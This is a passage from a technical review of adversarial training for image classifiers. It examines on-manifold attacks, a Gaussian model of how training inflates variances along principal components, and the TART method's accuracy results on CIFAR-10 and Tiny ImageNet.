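Although the attack's latent limit was generous, it probably did not change the true class of many examples. If the decoder had often turned 5s into convincing 6s, no network could have labelled both these and real 6s correctly, yet the latent-trained network was right almost every time. Some of the images may still be distorted digits that no one would write, and those would not be generalisation errors in Stutz and colleagues' sense.

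The close relationship that Stutz and colleagues found probably depends on what they varied. More training data removes errors all over the manifold, so average and worst-case error fall together, but changing the training method can remove the errors near most images without changing the average much. A classifier with no errors anywhere on the manifold has no on-manifold adversarial examples, so the two measures coincide in the limit.

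### How training changes the fitted variances

Xiao and colleagues explain the cross-tests with the linear model from the previous section, in which each class has a normal distribution. Training this model means estimating a mean and a variance along each principal component, and adversarial training estimates them from attacked images. To get an exact solution, Xiao and colleagues limit the average perturbation over the dataset instead of the perturbation of each image.

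Let λ be the true variance along a component and v the variance that adversarial training arrives at. The eigenspace attack multiplies an image's deviation from the mean by Lv/(Lv − 1), where a larger L means a weaker attack. The attacked images then have variance λ(Lv/(Lv − 1))², and training settles where this equals v. Solving for v gives their Theorem 5.4:

v/λ = ½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλ)).

For the generative attack, the multiplier becomes Lv/(Lv − λ), and if the data lie exactly on the generator's flat surface, Theorem 5.3 reduces to

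v/λ = ½ + 1/L + √(¼ + 1/L).

The right-hand side no longer contains λ, so generative training inflates every direction on the manifold by the same factor. The next table gives the factors for L = 10.

| True variance | Eigenspace training | Generative training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.002 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 13.7 | 1.19 |

As before, the two attacks' penalties are not comparable, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful.

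Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to the first column with all components of pixel space included. A direction in which images do not vary ends up with a variance of 1/L, which is 0.1 here. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training, like the ordinary attack, neglects on-manifold directions, which would explain why it fails against latent PGD.

The model explains less about generative training. Its classifier gives component i a weight of μᵢ/vᵢ, where μᵢ is the class mean along that component and vᵢ its variance, and classifies by the sign of the weighted sum. Eigenspace training divides the weight on a component of variance 0.1 by 2.62 and the weight on one of variance 1 by only 1.19, which rotates the decision boundary. Generative training divides every weight by 1.19, so in the model it changes no decisions for images on the manifold. In the experiments, however,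 it raised accuracy on MNIST under latent PGD from 10.74 to 96.78 per cent.

To look for the same pattern in deep networks, Xiao and colleagues attacked their trained networks and measured the variance of the resulting images along each principal component. Latent attacks on latent-trained networks increased the largest variances, and pixel attacks on PGD-trained networks increased the smallest. This matches the theorems, but random pixel noise would also be most noticeable in the smallest variances, because it adds the same amount to every component. Without a comparison with random noise, the pattern may reflect the attacks more than the training.

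The first column also suggests that adversarial training within the leading components should change little, since those have the most variance. The experiments roughly agree. Restricting the training attack to leading components did not make CIFAR-10 networks more robust to unrestricted l2 PGD, but it did give the best ordinary accuracy, 96.17 per cent with the top 100 components. The size of the gain is uncertain because of the doubtful baselines mentioned in the previous section. If the ordinary network's accuracy was really 95.71 per cent, the gain is about half a point. There was no gain on CIFAR-100.

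### Choosing training examples by their tangent component

TART, the method in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, leaves the attack unrestricted and uses the tangent space to decide which images to attack. For each batch of training images, it does the following:

1. Run ordinary PGD on every image with the full l-infinity limit.
2. Project each perturbation onto the tangent space at its image and record the length of the tangent part.
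3. Train on the adversarial examples for the half of the batch with the longest tangent parts.
4. Train on the original, unperturbed images for the other half.

In effect, the limit is 8/255 for half of the CIFAR-10 images and zero for the rest. The table compares the accuracy of TART with that of standard adversarial training, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64 photographs, and AutoAttack is a strong combination of four attacks.

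| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.72 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Standard adversarial | 81.53 | 37.06 | 35.89 |
| | TART | 83.47 | 37.72 | 36.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 55.97 | 7.50 | 0.32 |
| | Standard adversarial | 49.94 | 26.50 | 25.34 |
| | TART | 53.19 | 26.56 | 25.11 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. TART recovered about a fifth of that loss on CIFAR-10 and more than half on Tiny ImageNet, with almost no change in robustness. Each pass through the training data took about a quarter longer. Adding TART to three other versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also improved accuracy on unperturbed images, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

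TART's rationale is that adversarial examples with large normal components distort the decision boundary and so reduce accuracy on ordinary images. However, its selection rule barely controls the normal component, and the perturbations it keeps are still mostly normal to the tangent space. For a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the perturbations lay between 57 and 81 degrees from the tangent space, with an average of 74, while a random perturbation would lie at about 78. The normal component has 84 per cent of the perturbation's length at 57 degrees and 99 per cent at 81.

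The paper's theoretical bound limits the difference between a classifier's error rates on clean and training images to four times the total variation distance between the two sets. This distance measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Error rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. If the adversarial half of each batch lies off the manifold, the distance is a half, however far off the manifold those images are, and the bound is uninformative.

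A simpler explanation for the gain in accuracy is that half of TART's training images are unperturbed. When TART perturbed 75 per cent of each batch instead of 50, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.47 to 82.14 per cent, closer to the 81.53 per cent of standard adversarial training. Choosing the images at random would probably produce much the same trend.

The best evidence for the tangent criterion comes from artificial data. The experiment compared TART with a reversed version on a hemisphere divided into classes and embedded in a space of 100, 200 or 400 dimensions. TART attacked the quarter of the points whose perturbations had the longest tangent components and left the quarter with the shortest unperturbed. The reversed version did the opposite, so both used equal numbers of clean and attacked points. TART had higher average accuracy in all 18 settings, both with and without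 an attack. In one setting with 400 dimensions and eight classes, TART scored 96.9 per cent without an attack and 54.1 per cent under PGD, while the reversed version scored 91.7 and 50.9 per cent.

The choice of examples therefore matters on the hemisphere, though perhaps not because of their normal components. Near a border between two classes, the direction that raises the loss fastest tends to run along the surface and across the border. Choosing examples with large tangential components may therefore select points near class borders, where adversarial training is most useful. Comparing TART on CIFAR-10 with a version that attacks a random half of each batch would show how much of its advantage comes from using the tangent space.
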